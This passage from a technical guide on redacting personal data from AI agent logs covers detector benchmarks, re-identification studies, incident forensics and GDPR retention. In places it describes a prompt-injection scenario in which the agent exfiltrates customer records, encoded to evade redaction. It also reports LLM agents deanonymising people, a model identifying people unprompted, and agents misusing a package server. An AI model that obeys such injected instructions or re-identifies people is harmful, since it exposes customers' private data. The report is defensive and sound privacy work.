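Part of the difference comes from the scoring method. OpenAI's figures in the table are scored by token, so a detector that finds "Quay Road" but misses the "14" gets partial credit. Uppala counts a span only if its start and end are both exactly right. When OpenAI scored whole spans on PII-Masking-300k, F1 fell from 96.0 to 92.6 per cent.

The definition of personal data matters more. SPY counts only details about the person who asked the question, so a detector that also finds a relative's name loses precision. Steele's labels are much broader. Steele counts a company's email address for customer orders as a miss, although Privacy Filter is supposed to ignore it because its email category covers only personal addresses. These different definitions probably explain why Privacy Filter seems to flag too much on SPY and too little on web pages.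 Steele's other examples, such as a missed street address in a legal document, are harder to explain this way.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples from the new domain, raised the SPY score from 54 to 96 per cent. OpenAI used a tenth of SPY's training data for this, and using only 1 per cent of the data raised the score to 88 per cent. Some of that gain must come from learning SPY's rule about whose details count. A model tuned on SPY would therefore have learned the wrong rule for the retailer, which wants to protect the neighbour as well as Ana.

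The labels in a test can also be doubtful. Hsu and Berlin used a language model to relabel a later AI4Privacy dataset according to detailed written definitions. In five categories, including passport and card numbers, 59 to 86 per cent of the examples marked as personal data in either set of labels were marked only in the original set. One was "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which the dataset labels as containing a passport number although nothing in the sentence indicates a passport. The new labels are also questionable, since two other language models that judged a sample of the disagreements agreed with the new labels only 68 and 72 per cent of the time.

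OpenAI also published a corrected F1 of 97.4 per cent for Privacy Filter on PII-Masking-300k. A language model reviewed spans that Privacy Filter had flagged but the dataset hadn't labelled, and OpenAI stopped counting about 10,000 of them as errors. OpenAI also tried using a model to review labelled spans that Privacy Filter had missed, but made no corrections because the reviewing model agreed with people only 85 per cent of the time. The correction therefore mostly favours Privacy Filter.

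Privacy Filter also depends heavily on clue words. In OpenAI's tests on short English examples, recall was 86 per cent when a clue came before the identifier ("my home landline number: ..."), 71 per cent when it came after, and 58 per cent when there was none. For phone numbers, recall fell from 92 per cent with a clue in front to 32 per cent without one, and for addresses from 41 to 21 per cent. An agent's tool results often consist of bare values, like the lookup result in Ana's trace. If the tool returns field names such as "phone", the retailer should keep them next to the values when it passes the text to the detector.

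Results for other languages conflict. OpenAI reports an F1 of 88 per cent for Privacy Filter in Arabic and 90 per cent in Russian, on its own synthetic examples. Uppala found 4 per cent for Farsi, which uses the Arabic script, and 3 per cent for Ukrainian. But Uppala's test for these languages consisted of names in encyclopaedic text, on which the model scored only 40 per cent in English. Many of those names probably belong to public figures, and the model is meant to leave such names in. A retailer with Ukrainian customers would need to test the model on its own messages.

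### Patterns against name models

Yashwant and colleagues compared four redactors on 100 synthetic CVs: regex alone, Presidio, a hybrid that uses Presidio only for names, and a faster hybrid that takes names directly from spaCy. All four used the known-entity rule. Regex found 88.9 per cent of the personal data, and the other three found all of it. None of the four removed any of the 600 business terms that were supposed to stay.

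The CV template largely determined these figures. Every CV had nine scored pieces of personal data, including one referee's name. The regex redactor found everything except that name, so it scored 8 out of 9, or 88.9 per cent. If each CV had also included a second referee's name and phone number, it would presumably have scored 9 out of 11, or 82 per cent.

The perfect scores are also weak evidence, because the known-entity rule already covered the applicants' own names. The spaCy model was needed only for the referees' names, which the generator picked from a list of five. Yashwant and colleagues caution that their result applies only to this collection, and they expect all the designs to miss some data in messy real text. The comparison is still good evidence that patterns alone will miss people the operator doesn't know about, such as Ana's neighbour.

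### What messy text does to each detector

*Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) tested detectors on 100 tidy synthetic examples and 560 messy ones, all written for the study. The messy examples imitate the way people type, with missing punctuation, typos, abbreviations, slang and mixed languages. The table gives recall on tidy text, then on messy text, for Presidio and for Qwen2.5-3B, a small general language model.

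| Type | Presidio | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 97% → 95% | 73% → 78% |
| Places | 73% → 46% | 94% → 47% |
| Email addresses | 100% → 95% | 100% → 94% |
| Phone numbers | 80% → 76% | 100% → 100% |
| Card numbers | 90% → 70% | 100% → 54% |
| US Social Security numbers | 100% → 100% | 100% → 92% |

Presidio missed email addresses written as "john at gmail dot com" and phone numbers with extensions, because its patterns didn't cover those formats. The language model handled typos better, but its output was unreadable for 14 of the 560 messy texts, so software relying on it would have redacted nothing from those texts.

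Some of the language model's errors matter less for redaction than the table suggests. Zafar and Nowaczyk counted a finding only if it had the right type. The model often labelled a card number as a Social Security number, or included a city in a longer street address. Both counted as misses, although a redactor would still have removed the text. But Zafar and Nowaczyk also accepted any overlap with the right span, so a detector could get full credit for removing half a name. These recall figures therefore don't directly measure the share of personal data that would remain in a log.

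Zafar and Nowaczyk recommend running all three kinds of detector together and merging their findings, though they haven't tested this design. If the software redacts whatever any detector flags, personal data stays in the text only when every detector misses it, but the false alarms also add up. Combining detectors helps less when they share a weakness, and they all had difficulty with unfamiliar place names.

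The gaps are larger in tests that account for sensitivity. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, Presidio found only 7 per cent of the most sensitive items, compared with 74 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 77 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presidio also found 2 per cent of partial mentions, such as the last four digits of a card, which are common in support conversations.

### Numbers mistaken for identifiers

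False alarms are a particular problem in text full of numbers. Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, studied 1,000 online maths lessons that a tutoring company had already redacted with Presidio and its own rules. A language model, using prompts that the researchers refined by checking its output, judged that 65 per cent of the redacted messages had lost text that wasn't personal. In one message, the redactor had replaced the decimals of 1335.8571, the answer to a division, with a driver's licence placeholder. The company's system had also missed names in 159 messages. In the researchers' simulated examples, Presidio finds the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia", which suggests that small differences in typing matter.

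The researchers filled the gaps with invented details to create a benchmark called MathEd-PII, and then ran several detectors on it.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 25% | 75% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, basic prompt | 89% | 76% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, told which passages were maths | 89% | 76% | 82% |

Presidio wrongly flagged 3,386 items as dates in a collection that contained three real ones. The language model had almost the same recall but far fewer false alarms. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to prompts that explain the mathematical context, but the basic prompt worked just as well for Gemini, so most of the improvement came from using a language model rather than from the prompt. A language model also helped create the correct answers used for scoring, which may favour detectors that use language models.

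Dates caused errors in other tests too. In *SurrogateShield* (2026), only about half of the dates that Presidio reported as birth dates were birth dates, because its date detector accepts any date. Dates made up 44.5 per cent of Privacy Filter's false alarms on a small sample set in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026).

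Agent logs resemble maths lessons in this respect. They are full of timestamps, order numbers, durations and error codes, and few of these are personal data. Precision falls when real identifiers are rare, even if the detector itself doesn't change. Suppose it finds 98 per cent of real identifiers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other numbers:

| 10,000 numbers, of which | Correct findings | False alarms | Precision |
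|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 are personal | 4,900 | 250 | 95% |
| 100 are personal | 98 | 495 | 17% |

Many benchmarks resemble the first row because almost every text in them contains personal data. Hsu and Berlin allowed for this by setting each detector's threshold on 100,000 real chatbot conversations, so that all the detectors they compared had a similarly low false alarm rate.

### Long documents and system logs

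*REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on 200 long documents, including tax forms, medical notes, code and logs. It divided sensitive text into mandatory items, which a redactor must remove, and contextual items, which it may remove or leave. In a trial, 85 people redacted 89 per cent of the mandatory items but only 48 per cent of the contextual ones. Some redacted nearly all the contextual items and others hardly any, so a test that accepted only one answer for each would partly measure agreement with the people who wrote it.

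Their measure, the R-Score, is stricter than F1. Leaving out the penalty for untidy edges around contextual items, it is:

```text
R-Score = mandatory items covered / (all mandatory items + false alarms)
```

A redactor that covers 9 of 10 mandatory items and makes three false alarms scores 9/13, or 0.69. Its F1 would be 0.82. A false alarm counts double if it covers the whole gap between two items.

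| Model | All 200 documents | 17 system logs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| GLiNER, version by Gretel | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The two general language models, both since superseded, redacted each document with a file-editing tool. Claude had the highest average score of all the models, 0.71. On 48 of the ordinary documents, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 and the participants' majority decisions scored 0.77, so the best models are about as good as careful non-experts at this task.

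All four detectors did much worse on logs, and their ranking changed. Gretel's small model beat Privacy Filter there and came close to GPT-5.4, so a detector's overall rank is a poor guide to how it will do on logs. The researchers generated these logs themselves and filled them with sensitive details. The logs resemble web server and database records more than agent traces, but they are still closer to the retailer's data than CVs are.

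### The chance that a trace keeps an identifier

A recall of 98 per cent sounds high, but a trace contains many identifiers. If a trace has 20 and the detector misses each one independently, the chance that at least one remains is:

```text
1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%
```

| Recall | Chance that at least one of 20 remains |
|---|---|
| 90% | 88% |
| 98% | 33% |
| 99.5% | 10% |
| 99.74% | 5% |

In reality, misses aren't independent, because a detector that fails to recognise "Novak" in one sentence will probably miss it in the next. If the 20 identifiers are five different values that appear four times each, and the detector either finds all four copies of a value or misses them all, the chance that something remains falls to 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10 per cent. The average number of missed identifiers is still 0.4 per trace, so fewer traces still contain personal data, but each of those contains more.

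Because a redactor's misses are not independent, the same people may also be exposed repeatedly. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter may be more likely to miss names that were rare in its training data. A customer with such a name could appear unredacted in every trace, even if average recall across all customers is high.

Some copies of a value can also be harder to find than others. The detector may recognise Ana's postcode in a sentence but not in a web address, and one remaining copy is enough to reveal it. The retailer can search the whole trace for every value that the detector finds anywhere, so that a value remains only if the detector misses every copy. It can also search for everything in Ana's database row, as the known-entity rule does for names. Both searches have to allow for different spellings of the same value.

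### Running time

Redaction takes little time on short texts. Yashwant and colleagues timed their four designs on an ordinary processor, using CVs averaging 523 characters, and compared the times with a typical language model call of 9.12 seconds.

| Design | Time per text | Share of a model call | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regex | 0.20 ms | 0.002% | 0.8 ms |
| Presidio | 37.59 ms | 0.41% | 5.0 s |
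| Presidio for names, regex for the rest | 30.23 ms | 0.33% | 1.4 s |
| spaCy for names, regex for the rest | 13.48 ms | 0.15% | 1.7 s |

Start-up time matters little for a service that runs all day, but it matters more if the operator's cloud provider starts a new process for each burst of requests, because a customer might then wait five seconds for Presidio to load. Presidio ran first in the comparison, which probably shortened the hybrids' measured start-up times.

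Agent traces can be far longer than a CV. The run in OpenAI's tracing example lasted 97 seconds and had about 250,000 input tokens, or roughly a million characters. If redaction time grows in proportion to length, the fastest hybrid would need about 26 seconds for that input and Presidio about 72. Much of the input was repeated, so software that caches redacted text would need much less time. The retailer can also avoid delaying its reply to the customer by redacting the logs afterwards.

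Larger detectors need more computing power. Hsu and Berlin built a detector with 141 million parameters that processed text two to ten times as fast as three larger models, including Privacy Filter, and used at least 94 per cent less graphics memory. It had the highest recall in 9 of 14 comparisons under the datasets' original labels and in 11 under Hsu and Berlin's own. However, it detects only 12 kinds of structured identifier, not names or postal addresses, so the retailer would need another way to find those. A general language model is the most expensive choice because it adds a model call for each text.

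### Upkeep

The staff time needed to keep a redactor accurate probably costs more than running it. Staff have to adapt its patterns to each country. Yashwant and colleagues wrote theirs for US phone numbers, street addresses and ZIP codes, and note that a project in India would need patterns for Indian phone numbers and national identity numbers. A retailer that starts selling abroad has to add the new formats before foreign orders appear in its logs.

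Models that detect names need a stop-list of words they wrongly label as names. In the CV test, spaCy labelled "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person, so the researchers set the software to ignore any supposed name containing a word on the list. Without this, their hybrids would have removed some of the business terms they were supposed to keep. But a stop-list can also make the software miss real names. If it contains "jack", the name of a referee called Jack Smith may stay in the text.

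To test a detector, the operator also needs traces in which people have marked all the personal data. A small test can overlook rare misses. If a detector has 99 per cent recall, the test needs about 300 identifiers for a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one miss. These should be different values, since repeated copies of a few names add little information. If each trace took ten minutes to label, 300 traces would take 50 hours. Using invented customers in the traces makes the work safer, but the text around them should look like real messages and tool results.

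Fine-tuning also needs labelled data, and estimates of how much vary. Uppala trained an older model, XLM-RoBERTa, which overtook the untuned Privacy Filter after about 100 examples of customer support in French, German or Spanish, 500 of general English text, and 1,000 of medical text. When Steele fine-tuned Privacy Filter itself, 100 documents made almost no difference. Its F1 reached 92 per cent on health records with 500 documents, but only 82 per cent on web pages with 10,000. The retailer's messages follow a few common forms, so they are probably closer to the cases that needed fewer examples.

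Any change to the agent's tools can make the redactor less accurate. If a carrier starts returning the recipient's name in a new field, or the ticket system writes phone numbers in another format, recall may fall without an error message. Zafar and Nowaczyk recommend collecting each failure found in production, fixing it, and retesting the detector on both old and new cases. The old cases matter because a model that learns a new format may get worse at ones it used to recognise. The retailer could run this test whenever it changes a tool, just as it runs the network probes after changing the allow-list.

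The retailer also has to decide what happens if the redactor fails to start. Yashwant and colleagues suggest falling back to regex, which would miss some names but is much better than no redaction. That suits text sent to a model, since the customer is waiting for a reply. Logs are less urgent, so the retailer could hold its traces in its own systems until the full redactor works again.

False alarms also damage the record. If the redactor mistakes Ana's 12-digit parcel number for a phone number and her delivery date for a date of birth, an engineer can no longer check whether the agent looked up the right parcel. Adjusting a detector to raise recall often produces more false alarms. Steele adjusted Privacy Filter's decoder until it found 14 of 15 items in four sample texts, up from a handful, but it then flagged five times as much text and marked words such as "our" and "please" as people.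 Handling known fields such as parcel numbers by name, and using the detector only on free text, avoids the problem.

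## Can redacted logs still identify people, and can they still explain failures?

Re-identification means working out who a redacted record is about. A redactor can remove every name, number and address it recognises and still leave people identifiable by what they did, what they wrote or how many orders they placed. It can also remove the details that explain why the agent failed. Engineers diagnosing a failure and intruders trying to identify someone often need the same details, so an operator should test for both problems on the same logs.

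### One fault in five versions

In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built three data-processing workflows around invented customers, introduced faults, and produced several versions of each execution's trace. A diagnostic program read one version and could propose a change to the workflow's settings. The researchers then reran the workflow with that change on a copy of the data and counted the change as a success only if the output was correct.

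In one case, the workflow should have written out 64 records belonging to customer A. A faulty filter selected customer B, so the output contained 16 of B's records. To find this fault, the program has to detect that the records don't belong to the customer in the request, which it can do without identifying either customer.

| Version of the trace | What it shows about ownership | Final output | Can a reader identify A? |
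|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | The request and the records name different customers | 64 of A's records | Yes |
| Regex redaction | Placeholders for both customers | 16 of B's records | Yes |
| Schema redaction, which deletes chosen fields | Nothing | 16 of B's records | Yes |
| Comparison facts | No record belongs to the requested customer | 64 of A's records | Not with the matcher tested |
| Per-execution pseudonyms | The request and the records have different pseudonyms | 64 of A's records | Not with the matcher tested |

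Regex redaction replaced both customers' identifiers with placeholders. The program couldn't determine whether the placeholders stood for one customer or two, so it changed nothing. The regex patterns also missed customer A's email address, which was encoded in a notification elsewhere in the trace. The researchers' matching program decoded the address and compared it with a list of 32 possible customers.

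Redaction even made A easier to pick out. The raw trace also contained details of other customers, two of whom tied with A for the best match. The regex patterns removed their details but left A's encoded address, so A became the only match.

### Results for 240 executions

The main test covered 240 executions, 210 with a fault and 30 without, under 15 export policies, eight of which are in the table. A customer counts as singled out if the matcher ranked the right person alone at the top. The matcher sometimes did this from only a fragment of an identifier. A customer counts as exposed if a full identifier remained in a form the matcher could read.

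| Export | Correct output, of 210 faulty cases | Customer singled out, of 240 | Customer exposed, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 210 | 65 | 240 |
| Regex | 140 | 225 | 163 |
| Schema | 140 | 221 | 226 |
| Scrubadub, an open-source redactor | 210 | 153 | 240 |
| Presidio, default settings | 184 | 202 | 235 |
| Metadata only | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Per-execution pseudonyms | 210 | 0 | 0 |

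Every raw trace exposed the customer. The figure for raw traces is only 65 because most of them also exposed other customers, which produced ties. The success figures need a small correction because 20 of the 210 faults left the output correct without any repair. Of the 190 cases that needed repair, the program repaired 120 using regex-redacted traces and 95 using metadata alone.

Regex redaction mostly impaired the diagnosis of faults in which the workflow used the wrong customer's records or mixed several customers' records. The program detected all 60 of these faults with raw traces, but none with regex or schema redaction. It detected 115 of 120 structural faults, such as an incomplete scan of a file, using only metadata like row counts, error messages and settings. An operator who records no content can therefore still diagnose many breakdowns, but not an agent's use of somebody else's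 data, which is probably the mistake that worries customers most.

The identification figures also depend on the attacker's matching method. A simpler matcher singled out the customer in 49 of the 240 regex-redacted traces. The number rose to 225 when the matcher also handled fragments and disguised forms, such as "at" and "dot" written out as words. An operator who checks redacted logs with a plain search for email addresses could badly underestimate how much identifying information remains.

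### Comparison facts and per-execution pseudonyms

A comparison fact is the result of comparing values, such as "none of these records belong to the requested customer". Trusted software makes the comparison before it exports the trace, so the recipient gets the result without the values. In the trace of Ana's missing parcel, a useful comparison fact would be that the postcode in the first web address matched her previous address and not her current one, which would explain the failed lookup.

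Per-execution pseudonyms stay the same within one execution and change with the next. The software has to recognise every form of an identifier, including encoded copies. When a cruder method replaced only literal matches from a list, the matcher still identified the customer in 161 of 240 cases.

Pseudonyms let an engineer make comparisons that nobody planned, whereas someone has to think of each comparison fact in advance. Xu and colleagues found some evidence that this matters. Their diagnostic program used the same vocabulary as their comparison facts, which gave the facts an advantage, so they also tested a separately written program on 42 other faulty cases. It produced the correct output in all 42 cases with raw traces or pseudonyms, 39 with comparison facts, and 28 with regex or schema redaction.

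In two of the three cases lost with comparison facts, the export left out the column-separator setting that caused the fault. In the third, the facts correctly showed that two stages of the workflow had equal numbers of transactions but different total amounts. The program treated the difference in amounts as a second fault and couldn't choose between two possible repairs. The pseudonymised trace showed that the stages contained different transactions, so their totals didn't need to match.

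The main drawback of pseudonyms is linkage, which means recognising that two traces concern the same customer. Xu and colleagues measured linkage with AUC, the chance that a matcher rates a random pair of related traces as more alike than a random pair of unrelated ones. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Workflow | Comparison facts | Pseudonyms, new key for each execution | Pseudonyms, one key for all executions |
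|---|---|---|---|
| File conversion | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Reconciliation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Aggregation | 0.66 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Linking traces was trivial when all executions used the same key. Changing the key made linking much harder in one workflow but hardly any harder in another. The matcher could also use data hashes that remained in the exports, and the researchers didn't measure how much these contributed. Related traces also shared input data, so part of the matcher's score may come from matching files rather than people.

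### Identification by row counts

A trace can identify a customer without containing any form of their name or account number. One field in these traces gave the number of rows that the customer filter selected. An attacker who already knew every customer's row count could use this field to single out the right customer in 97 of 240 executions. This was true under all 15 policies, including the one that kept only metadata, because every policy kept the count.

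Removing seven counters of rows, bytes and keys from the comparison-facts export stopped the attack completely, and the original program still produced the correct output in all 210 faulty cases. The researchers didn't try the second program on this reduced export. The export also still included counts of distinct owners and negative amounts, which a different attack might use.

The risk to the retailer depends on how unusual a customer's count is. In the experiment, only three of the 32 candidates had any rows. Many of the retailer's customers will have two orders, like Ana, but perhaps only one has 412, and a former employee or a supplier might remember that number. Replacing exact counts with ranges such as "more than 20" would help if engineers don't need the exact figure.

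The zeros for comparison facts and pseudonyms have limited scope because the researchers wrote the pseudonym software for the same identifier formats that the matcher searched for. Real customers may write their details in formats that nobody listed. In a smaller test, a language model operated the workflows, and its explanations, tool arguments and tool responses became part of the trace. After schema redaction, these fields alone still exposed the customer in 127 of 144 executions.

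### What language models can infer from context

Xu and colleagues searched for identifiers and counts, but people can also reveal who they are in ordinary sentences. A job, a project and a date that each fit thousands of people may together fit only one. An investigator used to need hours to combine such clues, but a language model with web search can now do it in minutes.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on redacted interviews that Anthropic had published, in which scientists described how they use AI. They chose 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. The agent named nine correctly, as far as the researchers could verify, named two wrongly, and gave no name for the other 22. In a larger test, they removed the names and links from the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. The agent identified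 226 of them (67 per cent), and 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost one to four dollars. These users had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

Standard redaction does little against this method. Li, Wen and Li (*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, 2026) used 53 of the Anthropic interviews that an earlier attack had matched to particular people or small groups. After Presidio had redacted them, three models still identified 26, 27 and 40 of the interviewees. Wen and Li (*AgentDoxx*, 2026) wrote synthetic interviews based on real people who had publicised themselves online, so they knew the correct identities. They tested defences on 143 interviews that at least one model had already identified. Presidio changed only 0.42 per cent of the characters, and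 the average identification rate across 12 model set-ups fell from 75 to 62 per cent.

Wen and Li report that at least one model still identified the person in 85.3 per cent of the redacted interviews. The best single model, Kimi K3, had the same score, so the other models apparently identified nobody that it missed. Both studies of Presidio started with people whom a model could identify, so their rates show how little the redaction helped, not how many people could be identified from an average log.

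Rewriting the text protects people better but loses more information. In AURA, a system built by Li and colleagues, a model with web search first looks for details that could identify the speaker. The system then masks those passages, writes several vaguer replacements, and chooses the version that reveals least. The table compares AURA with other methods on the 53 interviews, and the last column shows what share of the information useful to a researcher remained.

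| Method | People identified, of 53, by three attacking models | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 96% |
| One rewrite by a language model, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| One rewrite by a language model, short instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| AURA, with details chosen for each interview | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

An engineer would probably lose more than these percentages suggest, because they may need the exact words the agent put in a search query, whereas a researcher may not mind if "a 2019 cello concerto" becomes "a piece of classical music". Wen and Li also tried replacing true details with plausible false ones, which cut average success to 34 per cent. That is a poor choice for a log because it makes the record untrue. Rewriting seems better suited to evaluation sets that a company wants to share or publish.

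The most relevant evidence for agent logs is also the least alarming. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) selected 30 conversations that contained private matters from 1,916 ChatGPT sessions in their own group. They masked names, email addresses and file paths, then gave the conversations to an agent with web search. The agent correctly named one person, from a group of at most 12 users. For most of the other conversations, it narrowed the possibilities only to a broad set of people.

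A message about a missing parcel usually contains even less to search for. But a customer who explains that the parcel is a part for a rare instrument, needed for a concert next Friday, may be easy to identify. The risk is therefore low for most of the retailer's customers but high for those who explain their situation at length.

People are also easier to identify when there is more text from them. Lermen and colleagues tried to match film discussions by the same person in different online communities. They matched 3 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Permanent pseudonyms create the same problem in logs because they link years of a customer's messages, which is a good reason to change them with each run.

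A model may also identify people when nobody asks it to. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables, one anonymised and one not, with one person in both, and asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 worked out who the shared person was in 70 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the type of data, and GPT-5 did so in 0 to 25 per cent. An engineer who asks a model to analyse redacted traces alongside the customer table could therefore identify people by accident.

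A privacy instruction reduced Claude's average rate from 77 to 7 per cent and slightly lowered the quality of its work. However, such instructions may only stop the model from stating the name. When Wen and Li tested a similar instruction, the model had already retrieved the name in 37 per cent of the cases where its response withheld it. If the operator records those runs, the new log will contain the name.

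Writing style alone can sometimes identify an author. In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously* that Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised her from unpublished drafts and from things she wrote at school. She got the same answer on a friend's computer and through the API, according to SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026). Piper has published a great deal, so her experience is weak evidence that a model could identify ordinary customers. The ability also varies between versions. A later post, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, describes Opus 4.8 refusing or failing in some attempts and succeeding in others.

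Because redaction leaves these risks, access to the redacted logs also matters. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a US federal court upheld orders that OpenAI give news organisations 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs for a copyright case. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that, besides de-identification, the judge cited the limited size of the sample and an existing protective order. The retailer could similarly keep its redacted traces confidential rather than treat them as anonymous data that anyone may have.

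### Finding the agent responsible

A log can be good enough to detect a failure but not to find its cause. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tests detection and diagnosis separately, and treats a case as unanswerable if the visible record fits several causes. An engineer with a heavily redacted log should likewise be willing to conclude that the cause is unknown.

When several agents work together, an investigator first needs to know which of them did what. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, give each agent a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. An auditor with all the keys can then estimate which agent wrote each passage, even if only the final text remains. The method assigned 82 to 87 per cent of tokens to the right agent. Replacing names, email addresses and other personal data with placeholders made almost no difference to accuracy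 in seven of nine arrangements of agents and lowered it slightly in the other two, which each had six agents.

This result doesn't show that ordinary logs stay readable after redaction. The watermark is spread across all the words, so replacing a few barely weakens it. The operator also has to control how the model selects its words, which most customers of a hosted model can't do. Even then, the watermark only shows who wrote a passage, so it can't be used to check whether the agent looked up the right customer.

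The researchers also removed the agents' names from records of failed runs and asked a language model which agent was responsible for each failure. With the best method, the model's accuracy fell from 54 to 4 per cent, and the watermark raised it only to 24 per cent. Agents' names aren't personal data, so an operator should make sure the redactor leaves them alone, particularly if the agents have human names.

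### Investigating a leak from redacted logs

Suppose a hidden instruction leads the retailer's agent to send customer records to a permitted destination, and the retailer finds out three weeks later. With typed placeholders, the trace shows when the request left, where it went, and that it contained about 40 names and email addresses, but not whose they were. The retailer might then have to warn every customer whose data the agent could have reached. Consistent pseudonyms would show that the request concerned 40 different people, but an investigator with only the trace still couldn't contact them.

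The agent may also have encoded the records before sending them, as an injected instruction can require. The redactor may then fail to recognise them, leaving a copy in the log that an investigator, or anyone else with access to the log, could decode.

The retailer has to prepare for this before any leak. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence from AI systems by how quickly it disappears. The full text a model received ranks near the top, because it usually vanishes with the request unless somebody logged it. Running the agent again may not reproduce what happened, since models can answer the same input differently and the provider may have changed the model. The retailer should therefore record the model version, the settings and the tool versions for every run. None of these is personal data, so the retailer doesn't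 need to redact them.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the conflict between keeping evidence and protecting privacy, and warns that attackers can sometimes recover pseudonymised data. The experiments above didn't test how to manage this conflict after a real leak, so the comparison below is based on reasoning about what information each method keeps.

| Method | What an investigator can learn | What the operator gives up |
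|---|---|---|
| Sealed raw copy, deleted after 30 days | Everything in the original trace | Privacy if someone steals the copy and its key; all the extra evidence if the leak comes to light later |
| Emergency access with a log of every use | Whatever the protected store contains | Speed; also, the log reveals misuse only after it has happened |
| Keyed pseudonyms | Which known customers appear in a trace | Privacy if someone steals the key; the exact text, and people missing from the customer list |
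| Row numbers in the database's own log | Whose records the agent read | Certainty about which of those records left |

A **sealed raw copy** is the full trace, encrypted as soon as the logging software writes it. With public-key encryption, the software needs only the encryption key, and the retailer can keep the decryption key on a separate system. An intruder who takes over the logging software then can't read old copies, but can still read new traces as they arrive.

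It is difficult to decide how long to keep the copies. When agents at OpenAI misused a package server, their first known step came about eight weeks before the outage that led the company to act. If the logs had been kept for only 30 days, the records of that step would have been deleted before the outage. The retailer could suspend deletion for any run in which the egress proxy refused a request, since a refusal may be the first sign of an attack. That rule wouldn't save the evidence in the example above, because the destination was on the allow-list and the proxy refused nothing.

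**Emergency access** limits who may open the protected data. An engineer gives a reason, a second person approves the request, and access ends after a few hours. The system records which traces the engineer opened, which discourages browsing out of curiosity, but only if somebody reads those records. If engineers need raw traces every day to fix ordinary faults, approval will probably become as automatic as it did for Claude Code's permission prompts. More useful redacted logs make emergency access safer because engineers need it less often.

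**Keyed pseudonyms** let an investigator find the affected customers without keeping a raw copy. The software can calculate a separate key for each run from one master key, using HMAC, a standard form of keyed hash:

```text
run key   = HMAC(master key, run number)
pseudonym = HMAC(run key, customer's email address)
```

After a leak, an investigator with the master key calculates every customer's pseudonym for the run in question and looks for matches. Even with a million customers, this takes only seconds. Anyone who steals the master key and the customer list can do the same. The law may still treat such pseudonyms as personal data. If the retailer deletes the master key, nobody, including its own investigators, can reverse the old pseudonyms this way.

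The method works only for people on a list. It would find Ana but not her neighbour, M. Osei, whose name came from the carrier's page. It also misses any identifier that the redactor failed to recognise.

**Row numbers** are a useful fallback. The server that reads the customer table can record the run number and the numbers of the rows it returned, and keep that record apart from the traces. Anyone whose data left from that table in that run will be in one of those rows. If the agent read 45 rows and sent 40, the retailer may warn five people unnecessarily, which is far better than warning everyone. Because this record shows whose data the agent used, only investigators should have access to it.

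Whichever method the retailer chooses, it may later have to prove that nobody altered the evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend hashing each item on collection and recording every transfer. Redaction complicates this because it deliberately changes the file. The retailer can hash the file before and after redaction and record the version of the redaction software. If the sealed copy still exists, an investigator can check it against the first hash and repeat the redaction. Once the retailer has deleted that copy, an investigator can still use the hashes to check that the redacted trace hasn't changed since redaction, but not to determine what the redactor removed.

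## How long must agent logs be kept, and what must be removed from them?

The sealed copies, pseudonym keys and row records that help the retailer investigate a leak are also personal data, so the law limits how long the retailer may keep them. In the European Union, data-protection law requires companies to hold no more personal data than they need, for no longer than they need it, but the AI Act requires some companies to keep their logs for at least six months.

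### What data-protection law requires

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) applies to the retailer if it sells to people in the EU, even if it has no office there. The retailer is the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the monitoring service is a processor, which handles the data on the retailer's behalf. Article 5 of the GDPR contains the principles that matter most for logs.

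| Principle | Effect on the retailer's traces |
|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | Traces kept to investigate faults aren't freely available for marketing |
| Data minimisation | Ana's past orders don't belong in a trace about a late parcel |
| Storage limitation | Traces that identify people have to go once that purpose no longer needs them |
| Integrity and confidentiality | The retailer has to protect traces against loss and unauthorised access |
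| Accountability | The retailer has to be able to show that it follows the other principles |

None of these principles sets a number of days, so the retailer has to choose a period and justify it with a better reason than that the logs might be needed one day. If customers usually report missing parcels within a month and engineers need two more weeks to investigate, the retailer could justify keeping logs for about six weeks.

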